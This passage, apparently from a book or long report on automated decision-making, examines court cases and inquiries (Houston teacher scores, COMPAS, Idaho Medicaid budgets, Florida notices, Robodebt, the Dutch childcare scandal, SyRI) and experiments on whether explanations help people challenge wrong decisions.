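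Another drawback of explanations is that they can enable gaming, in which people change an input without changing what it is supposed to indicate. An applicant who learns that her address lowers her score might give her parents' address in a wealthier district, which would make her no more likely to pay her phone bill. Earning more money, by contrast, would make her a better customer. A company thus has a stronger case for keeping inputs secret when they are easy to manipulate, but those are often the inputs with the weakest connection to the person's own conduct. Huang and Grote add that gaming is easier for people who are already privileged, so explanations could widen existing inequalities. For example, an applicant whose parents live in the same poor district as she does would gain nothing from knowing that her address affects her score.

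## Houston's teacher scores and the right to check a decision

The Court of Justice gave CK a right to an explanation of her credit score but little way to check whether it was true. American courts have faced this problem under the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In practice, due process mostly means fair notice and a fair hearing. Public jobs under contract and many welfare benefits count as property. To decide how much procedure someone is due, judges weigh what she stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much a further safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much it would burden the government. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston applied this test to teachers who could lose their jobs over scores they could not recalculate.

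### How the model rated teachers

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved, using EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how the model compared the average test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The software then divided the teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of how much the result might vary by chance. The district sorted the resulting scores into five ratings. A score from −1 to 1 meant "no detectable difference" from the average, and a score below −2 meant "well below" it.

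Suppose, using invented numbers, that a teacher's students gained 3 points less than the state average, with a standard error of 1.4. Her index is −3/1.4 = −2.14, which puts her in the lowest group. If SAS had the wrong test results for a few of her students and the true gap was 2.7 points, her correct index would be −1.93, and she would move up a group.

The school board counted teachers at or below −2 as ineffective and wanted to keep no more than 15% of them. It added low growth to its grounds for not renewing a contract, and it judged principals partly by whether the district met the target. In each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014, between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective left.

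### Why nobody could reproduce a score

The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report, and a list of the students linked to them, with the share of each student's teaching they did. The teacher in the example could therefore understand her rating and object if the list included a child she had never taught.

She could not check the 3 points. SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores.

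The scores were hard to check partly because of secrecy and partly because the model compared teachers, which made each score depend on the results of other teachers' students as well. The district told teachers that to correct one person's data, it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher would need the data behind every score to verify her own. Publishing the code would not have provided that data, just as BOSCO's code does not contain a pensioner's income.

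A clearer letter would not have solved the problem either. The district could have written, "Your students gained 3 points less than the state average, which is more than twice the standard error." Most teachers could follow that with a little help. But they couldn't tell from the letter whether SAS had mixed up two classes, because it states the 3 points without the records behind them. To understand a result, a person needs to see how it follows from certain facts and rules. To verify it, she also needs a way to check that the facts are right and that the rules were applied correctly.

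### What the judge decided

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but they could not have the samples retested because none remained. An appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are well established, whereas academics still disagreed about value-added scores like theirs.

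The district replied that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the district could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. The remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". European courts instead weigh such secrets against the affected person's interests. The district also argued that the score was just one factor a hearing officer might consider, but Smith did not believe an officer could freely ignore it, given the board's targets.

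Smith used "accurate" to describe a score that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method, from the right data and with working software. A zero-knowledge proof of the kind Kroll and colleagues propose could have shown that SAS had followed its method, but not that the test results were right.

The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the model measured good teaching. They argued that the scores were unstable and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. But the Constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and the goal of having effective teachers, and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. Smith also rejected claims that the standard was too vague and that the district had denied teachers equal protection. On this reasoning, a district could probably dismiss teachers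 based on a crude model, provided the teachers could check its calculations.

Smith's ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial, but the parties settled in October 2017. Ravitch (2017), in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, reposted the union's announcement that the district had agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) describes a broader promise to stop using the system. The union's narrower version is more likely to reflect the agreement, since the union was a party to it. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

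### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentence

A year before the Houston ruling, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing. Prosecutors said the defendant, Eric Loomis, had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when refusing him probation. The company that made COMPAS would not disclose how the tool weighted its inputs.

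In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) wrote for the court that Loomis had been able to check the inputs to his score. His report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests. If that number had been wrong, he could have proved it. He could not find out how the program used his arrest count, but the court thought he could still dispute the score by pointing to other evidence.

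The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it must not be the deciding factor, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must also include warnings about the tool's limits, for example that its method is secret, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it rated too many minority offenders as high risk.

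These warnings give a judge reason to doubt the score but do not indicate how far to discount it. They also leave factual disputes about the tool unresolved. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk, while the state believed that it only compared him with other men. Neither side could prove its version because the method was secret. The court still approved the use of gender, reasoning that it made predictions more accurate.

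COMPAS was as secret to Loomis as EVAAS was to the teachers, so the two rulings differ mainly over how much the score counted. The Wisconsin trial judge claimed that the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS score, and Bradley accepted that the score had carried little or no weight. In Houston, a low score could be the main reason for dismissing a teacher. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on judges knowing what influenced them, and research on automation bias gives some reason to doubt that they do.

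### Care budgets in Idaho

The plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong* were adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community instead of in institutions. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, paid for their care. Every year an assessor recorded each person's needs, and Idaho's software turned them into a budget. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for one woman. The software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for her other needs.

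That is about as readable as the invented fraud score, and the notices included a copy of the calculation. But when the state cut people's budgets in 2011, the notices did not explain why the total had fallen. The state called its formula a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs. The courts blocked the cuts and held that people needed enough detail to prepare a defence.

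In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill rejected the state's third attempt at a notice. The notice had a box for assessors to tick if they had "observed or verified" a change, such as an improvement in someone's ability to dress. An assessor might have ticked the box because of a relative's remark, and the person being assessed would not have known what to dispute. Winmill therefore wanted notices to include both the change and what the assessor had relied on.

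The plaintiffs' lawyers also examined how the state had built the tool, and found problems that no notice would have revealed. The state had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733, because so many contained errors or gaps. One record listed a person's budget as 24 million dollars. State officials estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of people. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed, though people with obviously low budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

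Winmill held that such an unreliable tool itself violated due process, and ordered the state to improve and regularly test it. This went further than the Houston ruling, in which Smith judged the model's quality under the much more lenient rationality test.

People in Idaho also needed access to their assessors' work. Assessors filled in a 20-page booklet and copied the points onto worksheets by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Because a publisher owned the booklet's copyright, the state let people look at their answers but not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. Winmill ordered the state to let people use the relevant parts of the booklet in appeals, and suggested confidentiality orders to protect the publisher.

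Even that would have done little for someone who could not read the notice. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state relied on volunteers to help them appeal. Winmill required the state to get a commitment from a competent helper before confirming any cut.

The state agreed in a settlement to replace the tool, aiming for 2019. It chose a new assessment whose publisher would not let recipients see the manual. Another judge ruled that withholding the manual from them throughout an appeal "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill found the state in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline, but did not blame it for choosing that assessment. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed the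 tool, and apparently no one in it foresaw a problem with the manual. Idaho still had no replacement in November 2025, so even when people have a right to check a tool, getting a better one can take years. An agency could avoid some of the delay by agreeing on access to the manual before it signs a contract.

### Florida's notices in 2026

In the most important recent ruling, on 6 January 2026, Judge Marcia Morales Howard found that Florida had violated due process when it removed people from Medicaid for earning too much. The rule was public, but the letters sent to people were inadequate. *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), an account by lawyers on the winning side, quotes the judge as saying that the notices "border on the incomprehensible". WLRN's *Court rules Florida Medicaid termination letters fly in face of federal law* (2026) reports that the state had to send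 proper notices to roughly 500,000 people.

According to Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), Florida had argued that the public is presumed to know the law and that recipients could ask its call centre or a local office for details. But the call centre blocked 54% of calls, and callers who got through often waited more than an hour and sometimes got wrong answers. Howard held that the state could not leave people to find out for themselves why they were losing their insurance.

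A Medicaid notice in Florida must now state the household size and income the state used, the category the person was in, any change of category, and the income limit. The rule is simple enough that a person can recompute the result from those facts. One mother of seven lost cover for her one-year-old, apparently because the state had not counted everyone in her household, and household size determines the income limit. If the notice had stated the household size, she could have seen the mistake without a lawyer. A similar list would not have let a Houston teacher recompute her score, because the score also depended on a secret method and on thousands of other people's results.

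A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. Some errors will still be hard for recipients to find. Kimber Taylor and her newborn son were entitled to stay on Medicaid whatever she earned, because the programme protects children and women who have recently given birth. She did not know this and believed the call centre when it told her she earned too much. A notice giving her correct income and the correct limit might have strengthened that belief unless it also explained that neither number affected her eligibility.

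## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Florida's Medicaid letters left out the facts behind decisions made under a lawful rule. Australia's Robodebt notices left out both the facts and the rule, which turned out to be unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used that rule to claim money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. In the same years, the Dutch tax office was wrongly treating parents as fraudsters and making them repay their childcare benefits. Public inquiries later worked out who had known what in each scandal. Their reports show where accountability failed in Bovens's sense, which requires an account, a forum that can judge it, and possible consequences.

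### How averaging creates a debt

Robodebt used no machine learning. A program compared the income people had declared to the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, with the income employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole financial year. But Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

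Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly declares no income. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and works for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She has earned A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. (These benefit rules are invented.)

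| For each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing her bill to A$5,720, although she owes nothing.

Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It can also understate the debt of someone who cheated. A man who earned A$2,000 a fortnight while claiming, and nothing for the rest of the year, was not entitled to any benefit and owes A$7,800. Averaging puts his debt at A$5,200, the same as hers, because the yearly total does not show when either of them worked. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher quoted by ANU Reporter, says experts have long known that many recipients' earnings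 vary during the year.

### What the letters left out

A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials had for years compared the same two sets of records only to decide which files to examine. They reviewed about 20,000 a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the government planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without staff, and recipients had to disprove the result.

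The first letter told people to go online and check an employer's name, an income figure and a period. The department left its compliance division's phone number off these letters so that people would have to respond online. The woman in the example might well have confirmed the A$26,000, since she did earn it that year. Nobody warned her that the department would then average it, and the debt notice did not explain the calculation either.

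Payslips could have cleared her, but the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months, and the reviews went back as far as five years. Some employers had since closed. Many former recipients never saw the first letter because it went to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. Only about 40% of people had made contact in trials in 2015, so officials could have expected most people not to respond. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

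### What officials knew

Officials had a clear account of the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. A policy adviser added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services told ministers that, according to this advice, the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

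Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the government would keep assessing income as before. It did not mention averaging. The commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan no longer needed a change in the law. An honest proposal would have meant asking parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The commission was certain that parliament and the public would have objected.

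In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. By December newspapers were publishing many stories about false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the responsible minister to explain how averaging caused them. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then. Instead, the Department of Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who said, without citing any statute or case, that averaging was permissible "as a last resort".

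The department gave this advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, but held back the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. Officials then told him that the plan had since changed to let recipients correct the data. The plan had always included this, so the Ombudsman, as the accountability forum, received a false account. In his April 2017 report he did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

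### How the department avoided a ruling

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but few did. The commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal did not accept a debt based on averaging and 114 in which it accepted averaging, according to the Canberra Times. These 545 cases amount to about one for every 700 of the 381,000 people who later received refunds. To appeal, people needed some idea of what had gone wrong, which the commission thought was "virtually impossible" to work out from the department's documents. The lack of explanations therefore kept cases away from a tribunal that usually ruled against the department.

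The tribunal's decisions also had little effect beyond the individual case. The department would obtain other evidence about that person's income, as the tribunal had ordered, and keep averaging everyone else's. It could have appealed decisions it disagreed with and obtained a ruling from a higher level, but it did not. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find them. A manager of the appeals branch told the commission that her staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily (2023). She also admitted that she had not read the 2014 legal advice. The department could have found the recurring objection to averaging without reading every decision, but it needed to assign someone to look for it.

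In August 2018 a law firm hired by the Department of Social Services wrote a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised. When a recipient, Masterton, sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the Department of Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. That September the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, wrote that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady amount over the whole period. The government conceded a second case, brought by Amato, and in November 2019 the court declared that averaged tax data could not prove a debt.

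The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who later found that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing its decisions. The tribunal could overturn a debt, but the department faced no consequences for continuing to raise others in the same way.

### Compensation and findings against officials

The government had expected its package of welfare measures, of which Robodebt was the main part, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action, which paid recipients about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission revealed more about what officials had known. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved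 a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, and most payments to people who choose a fixed sum are due between October 2026 and March 2027. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of roughly A$3,800 each.

Taxpayers bear these costs, while the officials have faced much milder consequences. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a public service taskforce found 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the Department of Human Services, committed 12 of the breaches, including failing to make sure staff sought legal advice.

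The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. In March 2026, the NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell (ACOSS, 2026).

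The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence. Some of their most important statements came from its own investigation, and criminal courts may not use them. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption body can force people to answer questions they could refuse in a criminal case, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. This gave the public a much fuller account but made punishment less likely. A legislature that wants both a full account and punishment can let one body compel testimony while police gather evidence separately, though that takes more time and money.

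### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended different kinds of explanation for different audiences. Benefit letters should explain processes in plain language. Where the government automates decisions, its websites should say so and describe how the process works. People affected by these decisions should have a clear way to seek a review, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that a body audit automated decisions, that important first-level tribunal rulings be published, and that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman.

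The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. Another recommendation, which was unnumbered, was to repeal the exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. Without that exemption, outsiders might have discovered much earlier that the 2015 proposal was misleading.

Reform has gone further inside government than it has for the people affected by government decisions. According to the NACC, the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on responding to the Ombudsman. But in September 2026, more than a year and a half after a public consultation on it closed, the legal framework for automated decisions, including review and expert access to the rules, was still missing. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create both the framework and the audit body. According to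 an article on her website (Kate Chaney, 2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes a current case that such a law would cover. An automated tool determines how much home care older Australians receive, and for most of a year staff could not override it even when they believed it was wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government agreed to allow corrections, but only of results that are "clearly incorrect". As in Robodebt's early years, a person must show that the tool made a mistake before anyone will change its result.

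### How Dutch parents came to owe everything

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs through a scheme run by the tax office, and parents pay the rest. In the early years, the office often checked claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") (Tweede Kamer, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes what could happen when the office found a mistake.

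Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's childcare costs 10,000 euros, the benefit covers 9,000, and a mother pays only 800 of the remaining 1,000. Under what the inquiry calls the "all-or-nothing" approach, the office could reduce her benefit to zero and reclaim the full 9,000 euros because of the missing 200. If it also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, it would refuse her a repayment plan suited to her income. She would have to pay 375 euros a month for two years, and if she could not, the office could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Officials often made a finding of intent or gross negligence because a parent had reported the end of childcare late, and in many cases no second official checked their decision.

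From 2013 a special team looked for childcare agencies that organised fraud. When the team suspected an agency, the tax office sometimes stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it, before investigating any of them. Parents then had to clear themselves with paperwork, and even a small gap in it could count against them.

### What the risk model contributed

The tax office also used a model to choose which applications to check by hand. The model was trained on past applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect, and one of its few dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the use of this indicator had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

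The model thus helped determine who faced a strict and suspicious check, and these checks fell disproportionately on people without Dutch nationality. But it did not set the all-or-nothing rule, stop the benefits of whole groups of parents or refuse anyone a repayment plan. The office had been reclaiming full benefits from groups of parents before 2013, and a perfectly fair model would have exposed other parents to the same treatment. It is harder to say how many families the model harmed, because parliament left risk profiles out of the inquiry's remit.

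Parents found it very hard to learn why the tax office suspected them. The inquiry called the information the office gave out extremely limited. It found that officials sometimes chose what to release with a legal or political result in mind when they answered questions from parliament, handled freedom of information requests or assembled files for court cases. A parent could therefore go to court without having seen all the documents about her case, and the judge might not have seen them either.

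### Courts that agreed and ministers who resigned

Australia's tribunal usually rejected averaging, but the department ignored its decisions. In the Netherlands, parents could go to court, but the courts failed to protect them because they accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The inquiry concluded that the law had never required this approach. Parliament had made the courts' failure more likely in 2005, when it passed the benefits law without a clause allowing exceptions for hardship. The government had argued that the office had to work like a machine because it had so many payments to make.

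Ministers received warnings too. In August 2013 civil servants told Lodewijk Asscher, the minister responsible for childcare policy, that reclaiming the whole benefit seemed a very heavy penalty for parents who had unknowingly broken the rules. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on the unfair treatment of 232 families. The ministry treated this as an isolated case, already dealt with, and ministers did not realise how many similar cases there were until 2019. Even then the tax office kept forcibly collecting money from parents in similar cases until parliament intervened that November. The inquiry blamed poor records and the division of responsibility between ministers, but did not accept either as an excuse.

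The inquiry reported in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. This is about as severe a political consequence as a parliament can impose, though an election was only two months away and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next government. In the debate that followed, one speaker argued that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem (Tweede Kamer, *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021).

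Later findings support that view. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax office 2.75 million euros for unlawfully using nationality data, including in the risk model. The state in effect paid this fine to itself. In 2024 a second, broader parliamentary inquiry concluded that government, parliament and the courts had all failed people, and that such a scandal could happen again.

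### A system the court could not check

In February 2020, while the childcare scandal was still unfolding, a Dutch court ruled on SyRI, a system the government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI combined up to 17 categories of personal data from several public bodies and compared them with a risk model. The authorities could file a risk report on anyone who matched the model and keep it for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person. Several civil society organisations, a trade union federation and two individuals therefore challenged the legislation itself, without having to show that SyRI had flagged a particular person.

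The claimants said that SyRI used deep learning to search citizens' data for patterns. The state said that it merely looked for discrepancies between records, using a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court (2020) could not tell whether the state was right, because the state would not disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew them. The state gave the court no other information that would have allowed an objective check.

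The Hague District Court concluded that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, and declared it not binding. The court's summary of the judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), calls the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court did not find that SyRI had flagged the wrong people. *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter*, by Çapkurt and Schuurmans, points out that the court also agreed with the state that the government should use new technology against fraud.

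SyRI is the only case here in which refusing to give an account had a prompt consequence. Under human rights law, the state had to justify intruding on people's privacy, so the court did not need proof that the system was harmful. In Australia, by contrast, the department put the burden of proof on recipients. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, other Dutch authorities began to review their own systems after the ruling. But risk scoring continued. Rotterdam kept using its welfare fraud model until 2021, and Amsterdam was still developing a new one.

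### Whether better explanations would have stopped the harm

A clear letter would have helped many Australians. It could have said, "We have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If you earned nothing while you were on benefit, tell us, and you will not owe this money." The woman in the example would have seen the mistake at once instead of simply confirming her yearly income. More people would probably have appealed. But the letter would not have reached people who had moved, and others would still have lacked payslips. The department could also have kept correcting individual debts while averaging everyone else's income.

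The officials who could have stopped Robodebt had been told in the 2014 advice what was wrong with averaging, and newspapers, welfare groups and the tribunal repeated the objection from 2016 on, so these officials did not need a better explanation of the method. The proposal to Cabinet left out the explanation most likely to have prevented the scheme. If it had included the facts that the plan relied on averaging and that the law did not allow this, ministers would have had to drop the plan or defend it in parliament.

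In the Netherlands, better explanations would have done less to counter the most damaging rule. The tax office could have written to the mother, "You paid 200 euros too little, so you must repay 9,000." That would have been accurate and easy to understand, and until October 2019 a court might well have upheld the demand. She needed a judge or minister willing to find the penalty unreasonable. An honest explanation of the risk model, though, could have helped. If the office had told applicants that it was checking them partly because they were not Dutch, they could have complained of discrimination, even if their paperwork also contained mistakes.

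## Experiments on understanding and acceptance

A clearer Robodebt letter would have helped only people who read it, noticed the mistake and decided to object. To study whether people notice mistakes and decide to object, researchers have shown volunteers invented decisions with different explanations. Other experiments measure whether explanations make people more willing to accept a decision. An explanation that does well in one kind of experiment can do badly in the other.

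### Spotting a wrong refusal

The largest of these studies comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 British adults five invented credit card applications, each with the applicant's profile, the lender's decision and a letter explaining it. Participants chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. Two of the decisions were right, and three were wrong refusals. Participants earned money for correct answers.

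Each participant received one of four types of letter at random. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, with the average for past applicants and the source of each item. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third added averages and sources to this shorter list. The fourth also stated the exact rule. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces one letter in which the rule was to accept anyone with "less than 0.5" debt collection accounts and "less than 0.5" late payments, meaning none of either.

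The table shows roughly what share of each group challenged the three wrong refusals, identified the most important factor, and felt confident about challenging mistakes.

| | All data | Factors used | Factors, averages and sources | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged a refusal that relied on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
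| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant data | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Felt confident | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Nearly everyone noticed the data error, because the letter mentioned a debt collection account and the profile showed that the applicant had none. The other two mistakes were in the algorithm's logic and were harder to catch. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £280,000 without considering income. The letter with all the data put that figure next to an average of about £43,000, which made the refusal look odd. The other letters left income out because the algorithm had not used it. They described the algorithm more precisely but made it harder to notice what the algorithm had ignored.

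Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons why more detail about the algorithm did harm. Readers had more to get through, and a stated rule may have led them to check whether the lender had followed it rather than whether it made sense. The second reason fits the result for the refusal based on one factor, where adding the rule to an otherwise identical letter reduced challenges by 12 percentage points.

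The trial has two limits. For the errors in logic, a refusal counted as wrong if it disagreed with the researchers' own prediction of who would miss a payment, so participants had no fact to check and had to rely on their judgement. Also, every group received an explanation, so the trial can rank the four letters but can't show how much better any of them is than a refusal without one.

The study's finding about confidence suggests that surveys can be a misleading way to evaluate letters. About 62% of those who saw all the data thought they had enough information, compared with 74% to 78% of the other groups, who judged the decisions less accurately overall. A lender that asked customers which letter they found sufficient would probably have chosen the letter with the rule, which led to the most mistakes.

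Predicting what a model will do is also a different skill from noticing when it is wrong. Belton and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it had badly misjudged an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

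In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), an experiment on decision-making with algorithms in government, even experienced participants failed to find all the mistakes. An agency therefore can't assume that its staff will catch every error before it sends out a decision.

### What people ask for

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a British city as they read invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. All the decisions went against the person concerned. The researchers used four styles of explanation:

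- input influence, a form of feature attribution
- sensitivity, a form of counterfactual explanation
- case-based, which describes a similar person from the training data
- demographic, which gives statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation

Participants wanted an explanation they could act on. One complained that a statistic about women's bank accounts gave "no information you can do anything with". Others asked about missing facts, such as a credit score or the reason a past customer had not repaid a loan. One felt there was no "sense of negotiation". Some objected to judging a person by what other people had done, and better wording would not have answered that objection. The study had only nineteen volunteers, all from an affluent university city, so it can't show how common these views are, but it does identify concerns that a letter may have to address.

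Larger surveys confirm that people want explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in total. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how important it was that they could understand various AI systems. The average was 3.7 in both countries. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points higher when the system distributed something scarce. An earlier study in the series, with 170 participants, found no clear difference between AI that made the decision and AI that only gave a recommendation.

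When participants had to choose between an understandable system and a more accurate one, however, they tended to choose the more accurate one, especially when the stakes were high and resources were scarce. These were the same conditions in which they had most wanted explanations. The result supports philosophers such as London, who would not give up accuracy for explainability, but it does so only where the two conflict. Survey participants also choose without knowing whether the system will get their own case wrong.

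People may answer differently after more thought. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios but valued explainability at least as highly in the other two. One reason they gave was that an explanation gives people a chance to learn and do better in future. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation when she applies again, whereas a patient mostly needs the right treatment. Thirty-six people are too few for precise estimates, but the difference between scenarios suggests that a general poll about "AI" is a poor guide to what a welfare office should do.

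### Explanation style and winning or losing

Binns and colleagues also tested their four explanation styles online, with 325 people in five groups. Four groups each saw only one style, and the fifth saw no explanations. People found the decisions about equally just whichever style they saw. Judging by the published test statistics, style explained only about 3% of the variation in whether people called the loan process fair.

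In a second experiment, 65 people saw one applicant's refusals explained in all four styles. The differences were clearer, and style accounted for about 8% of the variation in the same ratings. Case-based explanations did worst, particularly compared with sensitivity explanations. Most people who receive a refusal see only one explanation, so the smaller effect in the first experiment is probably more realistic.

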